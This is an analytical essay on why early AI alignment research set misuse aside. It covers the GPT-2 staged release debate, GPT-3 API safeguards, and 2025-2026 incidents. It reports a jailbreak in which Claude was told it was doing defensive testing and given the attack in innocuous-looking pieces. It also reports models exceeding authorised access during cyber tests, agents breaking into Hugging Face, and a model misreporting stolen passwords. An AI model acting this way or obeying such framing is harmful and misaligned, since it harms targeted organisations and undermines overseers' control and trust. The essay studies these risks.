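Later in the same talk, he described methods that penalise an AI for having a large effect on the world. Such an AI might advise on new laws but could not engineer a pandemic, even if it were "motivated to harm us". The harmful motive in this example is the AI's, but the penalty would apply no matter who wanted the pandemic, so it might also stop a system from creating one on a user's orders. It would be less reliable if the system only gave advice and the user acted on it.

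Richard Ngo came closer to defending the omission in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a widely read restatement of the case for worrying about AI. His argument has four steps. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future, leaving humans as only the second most powerful species on Earth. None of these steps requires malicious people.

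Ngo defined alignment narrowly. He drew on a distinction by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, between a minimal aim of avoiding catastrophe and a maximal aim of giving AI the right values for society as a whole. Ngo thought the maximal aim tied technical, ethical and political problems together, and that assumptions about ethics and politics could make the technical issues less clear. He accepted that people might have to make progress on all three, but adopted Christiano's definition for the technical part.

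Ngo's argument supports discussing the problems separately, but it does not show that any of them matters less. It justifies leaving misuse out of technical research only if misuse is an ethical or political problem, which Ngo did not argue. Part of the misuse problem is plainly technical, such as whether a system can recognise a poisoner who asks about one chemical at a time.

### People who did look further

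Some people who worried about the long-term future did consider the danger from malicious people. In April 2020, a month before Hubinger's overview, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They examined the risk that people with extreme traits such as psychopathy and sadism would gain great power, possibly with the help of advanced AI, and suggested ways to reduce it. They focused mainly on keeping such people from power and did not set out to design AI systems that would resist them.

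On 28 May, the day before the date on Hubinger's overview, OpenAI researchers released their paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. The paper included a detailed section on possible misuse, so machine-learning researchers could evidently discuss misuse in the same paper as a model's technical results.

The most important exception within technical research was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which appeared within days of the overview. It distinguished four cases of people handing over tasks to AI, depending on whether there was one person or many, and one AI system or many. The simplest was one person and one system. The 2018 reward-modelling agenda, of which Krueger was the second author, had limited itself to that case. Critch and Krueger thought researchers should worry less about it, partly because companies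 need to solve it to sell their products.

A tool that obediently helps the swindler with his cover letters has no fault if he is the only person considered, but once his clients are considered too, it serves him by harming them, which gives researchers a problem to work on. Critch and Krueger also included a scenario in which somebody deliberately releases a dangerous AI system. For each of 29 research directions, they considered how progress might do harm as well as good, which none of Hubinger's criteria required.

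Their framework is not a programme against misuse. They were concerned with human extinction, which most fraud and hacking will never cause. Many of the conflicts they had in mind are between people with legitimate but different wishes, and a fair compromise is the wrong way to settle a conflict between a swindler and his victims. Still, their work shows that technical researchers in 2020 could include more than one person in the alignment problem without waiting for a new kind of AI or training method.

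## The GPT-2 staged release and who worked on misuse

Specialists were already working on misuse when most of these alignment texts appeared. In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism attended a workshop at the University of Oxford. A year later, 26 authors published the results as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later joined OpenAI.

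"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" examines attacks that AI might make possible within about five years. Its main concern is that AI could make attacks cheaper. A criminal who wants to trick people by email can send one crude message to thousands, or can research a single victim and write something convincing. If software does the research and writing, the criminal can send thousands of convincing messages. The paper predicts similar changes in physical attacks, such as those using drones, and in political ones, such as surveillance and propaganda.

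Brundage and colleagues studied misuse, or intentional harm, and left accidents to AI safety, which they described as the effort to make systems reliably achieve the goals "their designers and users intend" without unintended harm. They also left out what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would later call structural risks, such as rivals neglecting safety to stay ahead, although they considered these urgent. Dafoe was one of the 26 authors, and he wrote about these risks with Zwetsloot a year later.

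They still wanted the two fields to work together. They asked policymakers to collaborate closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to let the danger of misuse influence what they studied. They also suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and keeping some systems in one place and licensing access to them. OpenAI tried something like the first idea in 2019 and the second in 2020.

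### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February, three days after the Lawfare article. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could often continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

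The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. OpenAI published only the smallest version, less than a tenth of that size, and also withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the choice was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what to do. In May it turned the decision into a plan for a staged release, in which it would publish the models from smallest to largest and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

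| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of machine-written text for research on detection; private access to larger models for partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

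Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how soon others would publish something similar, and what uses had already appeared. It thought this second model was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one, and believed many groups could already train an equivalent.

### What OpenAI could see of its attackers

In the November report on the release, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with few skills and little money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier could program reasonably well and might build a malicious product, such as a tool for spamming websites. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as teams working for a state.

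OpenAI monitored public forums for signs that anyone was misusing GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse, mostly soon after the February announcement, but no direct misuse. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by May. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

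This was decent evidence about the lowest tier but much weaker evidence about the highest, since a state propaganda unit has no reason to discuss its plans on a public forum. Such groups were also the best able to do harm, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring them was harder.

OpenAI therefore also asked outside researchers what an attacker could do. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a smaller set of texts. It made versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The experiment established that extremists could do this, but not that any had or that the propaganda would win anyone over.

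Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the machine-written stories, as a propagandist presumably would. By November the researchers had also compared the credibility of stories from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

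OpenAI treated the small final increase in score, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. But a staged release makes such increases look small, because each model is compared with one already public. The full model scored 0.84 points above the one released in May. The surveys were also fairly small. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the later paper on these experiments, the surveys about the three models took place on three different dates, and the first had 125 people for each version of a story. A difference of 0.19 between separate groups of respondents is hard to interpret.

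### Why 95% accuracy was too low

To detect machine-written text, OpenAI trained a classifier on GPT-2's output and ordinary web pages. It identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

To see why, suppose a website receives a million comments, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written comments, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones, or 49,500. Only about one in six flagged comments is machine-written, so if the website deleted them all, it would mostly be deleting comments by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would flag 9,990 machine-written comments and 990 human ones.

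Attackers can also adapt by changing how they sample text from the model or by fine-tuning it, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning lowered detection accuracy further. Publishing the detector helped researchers study the problem but also let attackers practise evading it. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to combine detectors with human judgement, public education and information about the accounts that post the text.

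### Remedies outside the model

Staged release limited who had the model and when. The detector was meant to help people identify text that had already been generated. OpenAI's discussions about publication with other laboratories and the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit group, were meant to change how researchers shared their work. None of these measures changed what GPT-2 would write, and the full model that OpenAI published in November would continue a phishing email as readily as a recipe.

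OpenAI had a good technical reason to work this way, because anyone who has a model's weights, the file of its parameters, can train it further, as the Middlebury researchers did. If OpenAI had taught GPT-2 to avoid extremist propaganda, a determined extremist could have fine-tuned it to write propaganda anyway. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) similarly warned that a malicious user who has an open model's weights can often remove its safeguards. Training might still have deterred casual abusers, who were most of the abusers OpenAI had seen on the forums.

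The attempt to change norms had some success. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and at first withheld the large versions. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

Withholding the model was less successful at preventing others from replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters before OpenAI published the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that delaying release works only if the models are difficult to replicate.

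By November, other groups had also released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give researchers an example of a complete staged release. At least the last stage, then, served more as a demonstration for future developers than as a barrier to misuse of GPT-2.

### The dispute over withholding the model

Many researchers objected as soon as OpenAI made its announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

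Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more careful case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. But a deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society survived because everybody knew about Photoshop.

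Zhang thought secrecy about GPT-2 would leave the public less prepared and damage a culture of open research in which anyone could check and build on a result. He would have accepted a short delay, with a fixed release date, for an especially dangerous deceptive technology. He also argued that GPT-2's samples were too incoherent for direct misuse. That argument soon weakened, because he had linked to the wrong samples and accepted in a correction that the unselected ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples.

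Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes public support. People had noticed fake comments during the US debate over internet regulation because so many used almost the same wording. GPT-2 could word every comment differently, and its trouble staying consistent over a long text would not show in short comments.

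He doubted that people could adapt to this as they had to Photoshop, because photographs mostly support what people say in words, whereas fake text would affect the words themselves. Websites could verify every user's identity, but people would lose their anonymity. Users could read only people they trusted, but this would strengthen echo chambers. They could also write at greater length than a machine could manage, but this would work only until machines improved.

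This is a good reply to Zhang, at least about astroturfing. Readers can doubt a suspect photograph on its own, but if they know that any comment might be fake, they have to doubt all of them, including the honest ones, and a propagandist may be content with that. Zhang's argument works better for fake news stories, which readers can check against other newspapers.

The two sides agreed more about replication. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government that wanted to interfere in an election could easily afford $100,000, but a small organisation that wanted to study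 or counter such a campaign often could not.

Zelikman conceded that the attackers with the most to gain were also the ones best able to build their own model, and he expected a copy to be online within months. He still thought the delay worthwhile because it gave lawmakers time to respond and let researchers practise making such decisions while the stakes were fairly low. Howard also valued the delay, which he compared to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he thought the best defence was for many people to have the same tools as the attackers, and in the end he said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

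The next nine months did not settle the argument. Opponents of secrecy could argue that OpenAI had been too cautious, since it published the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Defenders of secrecy could answer that the delay had given researchers time to build detectors, and that Zelikman's astroturfers would be hard to notice if they did their work well. The replications support Howard's estimate that secrecy would mainly restrain people without money or expertise, and also the view that a delay was the most OpenAI could achieve.

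### Access that OpenAI could take back

OpenAI had to choose a release method again with GPT-3. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an application programming interface (API) through which customers would send text to the model over the internet and receive its continuation, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. This resembled the licensed central access that Brundage and colleagues had suggested two years earlier.

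OpenAI gave three reasons for offering access through an interface instead of publishing the model. The interface would earn money for research, and it would save customers the cost of running a very large model themselves. It would also let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the model, whereas OpenAI could do nothing if somebody found a harmful use for a published one. It promised to end access for uses including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing. OpenAI may not have listed the reasons in order of importance, but the interface was a measure against misuse that also brought in enough money to cover its cost.

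By September, OpenAI required a review before any customer's application could go live. The company asked what the application was for, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. A customer could lower the risk by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length, or keeping the application to one topic.

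Suppose the swindler from the earlier example had applied in 2020 for access to GPT-3 to write cover letters. A reviewer might have rejected him, or OpenAI might have noticed hundreds of similar letters and closed his account. If he passed the review and stayed inconspicuous, GPT-3 would have written the letters. The safeguards depended on people and programs outside the model recognising what he was doing. OpenAI later found that misuse of the interface often differed from what it had feared most, which is a problem for any review based on a list of expected abuses.

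The interface also weakened the technical excuse for leaving the model unchanged. Someone with GPT-2's weights could undo any training that hindered misuse. Customers of the interface never received GPT-3's weights, and could train the model further only through OpenAI's own service, which OpenAI could supervise. Training GPT-3 to decline harmful requests would therefore have been more worthwhile than it was for GPT-2, though it might not have worked well in 2020, because GPT-3 had learned to continue text and did not reliably treat a prompt as a request.

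In the same June 2020 announcement, OpenAI told customers they could improve the model's performance on a task with examples or with "human feedback provided by users or labelers". Learning from human feedback was a main interest of OpenAI's alignment researchers. The company offered it as a way to get better results, and dealt with misuse through reviews, filters and account closures.

### Two sets of authors at one company

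OpenAI's alignment researchers published two important papers during these 20 months. Seven months after the GPT-2 announcement, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to write and summarise in ways that people preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the method using GPT-3-style models. They described the work as a project of OpenAI's "Reflection team", which Paul Christiano led, and said they were motivated partly by a longer-term concern about AI systems that do not do what people want.

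The alignment researchers and the people deciding on the release were thus working with the same family of models at the same company. They were mostly different people:

| Work on misuse | Number of authors | Authors who also co-wrote either alignment paper |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | 26 | Dario Amodei |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 announcement, February 2019 | 7 | Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei |
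| OpenAI, update on the release, May 2019 | 8 | Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu |
| Solaiman and colleagues, November 2019 | 15 | Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu |

Radford and Wu had built GPT-2, so one would expect to find them on any paper about it. Christiano, Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon, who were central to the alignment papers, are on none of the four author lists. Brundage and Jack Clark, who both worked on policy at the company, are on all four. Howard reported that Brundage was heavily involved in the decision to withhold the model. The November report's other authors include the partners from Cornell and Middlebury, whose expertise was in politics and terrorism.

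Amodei is the important exception. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems* and later helped write the 2018 report, the GPT-2 announcement and both alignment papers. He probably contributed little to the 2018 report, which lists its 26 authors in order of contribution and puts him last. Two of his co-authors on *Concrete Problems* also had some contact with this work. Jacob Steinhardt was fourteenth on the 2018 report, and John Schulman commented on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement, as did Dafoe.

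Author lists miss some of the contact between the two groups. Amanda Askell, who worked on the GPT-2 report, had also written a paper with Geoffrey Irving, one of Ziegler's co-authors, on how social scientists could help with alignment. Tom Brown, another of Ziegler's co-authors, was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, which has a section on misuse. Colleagues also talk without publishing together.

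Still, the lists make ignorance of misuse an unlikely reason for the narrow scope of alignment research, at least at OpenAI. Its alignment researchers worked for a company that had withheld a model for fear of misuse, a decision that newspapers around the world reported. More plausibly, they thought that capable colleagues were dealing with the problem, and that those colleagues' tools, such as access rules and threat monitoring, had little to do with their own.

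### What alignment researchers read that month

Outside the company, Rohin Shah edited a newsletter for alignment researchers. The two highlights of one February 2019 issue were the GPT-2 announcement and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, so subscribers learned about a prominent case of feared misuse and the three categories of risk on the same day.

Shah reported that OpenAI had taken the unusual step of withholding the model because of possible malicious uses. He said people had argued about this on Twitter for days, but he had not followed the debate closely enough to summarise it and referred readers to other sources. His own opinion of GPT-2 was about its abilities. He was surprised by how much difference ten times more data and a model ten times larger had made. He took this as support for the idea that such training could lead to generally capable AI, and as some evidence that machines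 would pass for human in conversation before then.

Shah and a colleague said more about risk when discussing the Lawfare article. The colleague thought that "structural" was too broad a label, and that "accidents" did not convey the danger of an AI that acts as an adversary. Shah liked the distinction between looking for an agent to blame and looking at incentives. Neither used GPT-2 as an example of misuse, although it was in the item above.

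The full list of contents also kept the subjects apart. Its large section on technical alignment had headings such as reward learning and adversarial examples, while the Lawfare article was under strategy and policy and GPT-2 was under other progress in AI. That was a reasonable place for GPT-2, since the announcement was mostly about a new model. But no heading under technical alignment would have led a reader to see the danger OpenAI feared as a technical problem for them to solve.

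Shah, an exceptionally well-read alignment researcher, had to choose where to direct his attention, and in this issue he studied what GPT-2 could do and left the argument about its misuse to others. It would be unfair to conclude from one issue that he did not care about misuse. He was open about what he had not read, summarised a great deal of research every week, and by October was citing work on detecting GPT-2's text as an example of coping with AI's impacts.

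The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hubinger's employer when he wrote his overview, treated the news similarly in its newsletter the following month. It quoted OpenAI's reason for withholding the model and linked to articles by Howard and others, without adding an opinion. The same newsletter reported Open Philanthropy's largest grant so far, $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that would begin with the connections between AI and security. The center's remit was much wider than misuse, but the grant fits the plan for dealing with misuse that Karnofsky had set out in 2016.

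## Whether misuse could wait

OpenAI's alignment researchers probably left misuse to colleagues because they thought those colleagues were handling it adequately. That could be a sound decision even if misuse was very dangerous, since nobody can work on everything. Four arguments support it. Misaligned AI may be a greater threat than misuse. Fewer people were working on misalignment. Companies and governments have their own reasons to stop misuse. And nobody can use an AI for any purpose, good or bad, until it follows instructions.

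These arguments do not appear in the alignment agendas of 2020. The fairest approach is to ask first what a careful researcher could have believed at the time, and then how misuse and misalignment developed.

### A danger nobody could undo

Someone who loses money to a swindler can go to the police, and a country can rebuild after a terrorist attack, but if misaligned AI systems took control of the future, nobody could correct the mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, presents the argument that developers build AI systems to be highly competent, competence brings power, and systems with the wrong goals end up directing the future against human interests. The group names Christiano among the people who probably accept this argument. It also lists the objections that AI systems may not tend to have harmful goals, that competence may not outweigh every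 other kind of power, and that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations.

Misuse can be permanent too. A dictator with an obedient AI police force might never lose power, and an engineered pandemic might leave no survivors. Althaus and Baumann wrote about malevolent leaders in April 2020, so people could have made this argument at the time. The worst misalignment, an AI takeover, should be compared with the worst misuse, because it will always look worse than minor misuse such as a fraudulent cover letter.

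In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. They sent the survey in August 2020, and 75 researchers replied.

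Three of the scenarios involved misalignment. In one, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these systems later fail catastrophically. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, until people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two were a war made possible by AI and deliberate misuse outside such a war. For misuse, the survey referred respondents to Karnofsky's 2016 essay.

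The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, so misuse was rated about as likely as each of the others. But three of the five were about misalignment, and the median estimate for those three together was 50%, four or five times the figure for misuse.

That supports the argument from importance, with large reservations. Respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario, including misuse, had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Many of the organisations on the mailing list existed largely because of concern about misaligned AI, so their staff were likely to rate that risk highly. The question also covered only existential catastrophes, which leaves out nearly all fraud and hacking.

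Even taken at face value, the figures do not justify ignoring misuse. Suppose that each doubling of effort on a problem does the same amount of good, and that this amount is proportional to the probability that the problem causes the catastrophe. The best split of a fixed amount of effort is then proportional to those probabilities. With 50% for misalignment and 10% to 12.5% for misuse, between a sixth and a fifth of the combined effort should go to misuse. This is only an illustration. When a reader tried to derive priorities from the survey, Clarke replied that the respondents were too uncertain and the scenarios overlapped too much for that. Still, a ratio of about five to one is a reason to put fewer people on misuse than on misalignment, but putting nobody on it would need some further argument.

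### Counting the people

Another argument could be that other people were already working on misuse. By 2020, banks had fraud investigators, email companies had engineers blocking spam, and every large government had people looking for terrorists. Very few people were trying to make sure that a future AI system would have the right goals. If each extra person working on a problem contributes less than the one before, a researcher does more good by joining the smaller group.

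The survey gives a rough idea of how small that group was. Clarke and colleagues approached 135 prominent researchers, some independent and others at leading organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. The whole field was larger, but the 135 included people who worked on governance, so there were fewer than 135 prominent technical researchers.

There is no comparable figure for misuse, because the count depends on whom one includes. If bank fraud departments are included, far more people worked on misuse than on alignment. But a fraud department deals with the swindler after he has the letters and has no say in whether a model writes them. In 2020, very few people were trying to build a model that would recognise and refuse him. Even OpenAI's misuse specialists worked on release, monitoring and detection instead.

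The argument from neglect was therefore a reasonable defence of working on misalignment but a poor defence of leaving misuse out of technical research altogether, because the technical side of misuse was at least as neglected as alignment.

### Reasons of their own

A company whose model writes phishing emails can expect angry customers, lawsuits and new regulation, and governments do not want terrorists to have better weapons. A misaligned model might give its owners no warning, because it could hide its goals and behave well for as long as it needed to. A researcher who expects businesses and states to deal with visible harms therefore has good reason to work on misalignment.

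OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 supported this expectation. A researcher there in the summer of 2020 could have concluded that misuse was a small problem and that the company had it under control.

The argument's weakness is that misuse often harms people who are not the developer's customers, such as the victims of a swindler who subscribes to the model. A company will care about them if courts, newspapers or its own staff force it to, but the strength of that pressure varies from place to place. Relying on states to prevent misuse is also awkward, since states themselves might carry out some of the misuse that Brundage and colleagues described, such as surveillance and propaganda.

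Companies also have a commercial incentive to work on alignment because, as Critch and Krueger had pointed out, they cannot sell a system that fails to serve its user. If incentives are a reason to leave a problem alone, they were a reason to leave much of alignment alone too. The exception is a model that behaves well only until it no longer has to, so the incentive argument fits Hubinger's research better than it fits the 2018 reward-modelling agenda.

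Fear of misuse can even make accidents more likely. A developer that trusts itself but fears what others would do with advanced AI has a reason to rush to build it first.

### The dictator who fails at alignment

Defenders of the argument from order think nobody can use an extremely powerful AI to take over the world until somebody has solved alignment, so alignment has to come first. Suppose a man who wants to rule the world builds such an AI without knowing how to align it, and it takes power for itself. Defenders count this as an accident, because the outcome would have been the same if he had wanted to cure cancer.

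This argument is convincing for the dictator, because he needs an AI that he can trust with everything, but much less convincing for the swindler. If a tool writes 100 letters and 30 of them are nonsense, he can delete the 30. A hospital using AI to prescribe medicine could not accept that failure rate. Criminals often tolerate more failure than honest users do, so some misuse becomes practical before the best legitimate uses.

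There was already evidence in 2019 that people could misuse an AI that was not aligned. The Middlebury researchers made GPT-2 write extremist propaganda that year, although it did not reliably follow anyone's instructions. The argument that misuse could wait also doesn't settle when to start work on it. If it takes ten years to learn how to stop a dictator from using an aligned AI, the work should begin before the aligned AI exists.

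In 2020 it was reasonable to believe that misalignment could do more harm than misuse in the worst case, that few people specialized in it, and that misuse of language models was not yet doing much damage. There was less reason to think that misuse could not begin until alignment was finished.

### What misuse became

Serious cases took about five years to appear. In August 2025, Anthropic reported in its *Threat Intelligence Report* that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, choose which files to take and decide how much money to demand.

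Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers aimed Claude at about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

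Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. The attackers could tolerate these mistakes, just as the swindler can tolerate 30 bad letters. This is strong evidence against the argument from order, at least for crimes short of world domination.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked "potential" attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Some of these may not have been real attempts, and outsiders can hardly check such claims. A developer's reports also cover only the customers it caught, so they show that serious misuse happens but are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

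Tests of what the models could do for an attacker are easier to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a company network and would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ranges.

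The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the security firm SpecterOps helped to make it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, and this one had none. On 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help:

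| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

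The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours of work.

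Even so, $168 is very little for the work of a skilled intruder, and Brundage and colleagues had worried in 2018 that AI would make skilled attacks cheap. The speed of change matters as much as the cost in judging whether misuse could wait. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months, and newer models then improved faster than even the newer estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, waiting until misuse becomes serious leaves little time to do the research.

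### The harm feared from GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI worried more about misleading text than about hacking, which was only a small part of its concerns. The harm from misleading text is harder to measure.

Researchers have since established that a conversation with an AI can change people's opinions. But a propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the AI. He could instead covertly bias a chatbot that they use for other things, which might reach more people but persuade each of them less.

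The astroturfing that Zelikman feared is different again, because it works without the reader talking to a machine. It is therefore less clear how much harm waiting did in persuasion than in hacking, where real attacks are on record and tests show how fast the models are improving.

### Misalignment in the same years

Recent incidents support the concern about misaligned AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In a separate hacking exercise, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that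 in nine of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

None of these was a catastrophe, but Anthropic has tried to estimate how likely one is. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Karnofsky co-wrote the report, and Hubinger and Ziegler reviewed it internally. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

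The reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends heavily on the models not having hidden bad goals. Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that they had severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly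 light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will not last. The following month, METR considered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests.

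This supports two of the arguments from 2020, that misalignment was worth taking seriously and that it needed far more research than it had, since the basic measurements are still missing six years later. It does not show that misalignment is four or five times as dangerous as misuse. The growing abilities that worry METR would also help a malicious user, so both dangers are increasing.

### Who acted, and how well

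The prediction that companies and governments would act against misuse has mostly come true. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stricter precautions as its models become more capable. Bowman and colleagues wrote that, as of October 2025, the policy had come into force mainly because of high-stakes misuse by people, and that the report on misalignment was practice for obligations that might come later. OpenAI trained its Astra model to better resist jailbreaks. In the company's tests of forbidden requests for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government set up AISI in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Its main subjects included cyber attacks, chemistry and biology.

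A company can have strong reasons to stop misuse and still fail to stop it, or fail to check whether its safeguards work. Astra still complied with about one forbidden request in twelve in those tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months before the company noticed.

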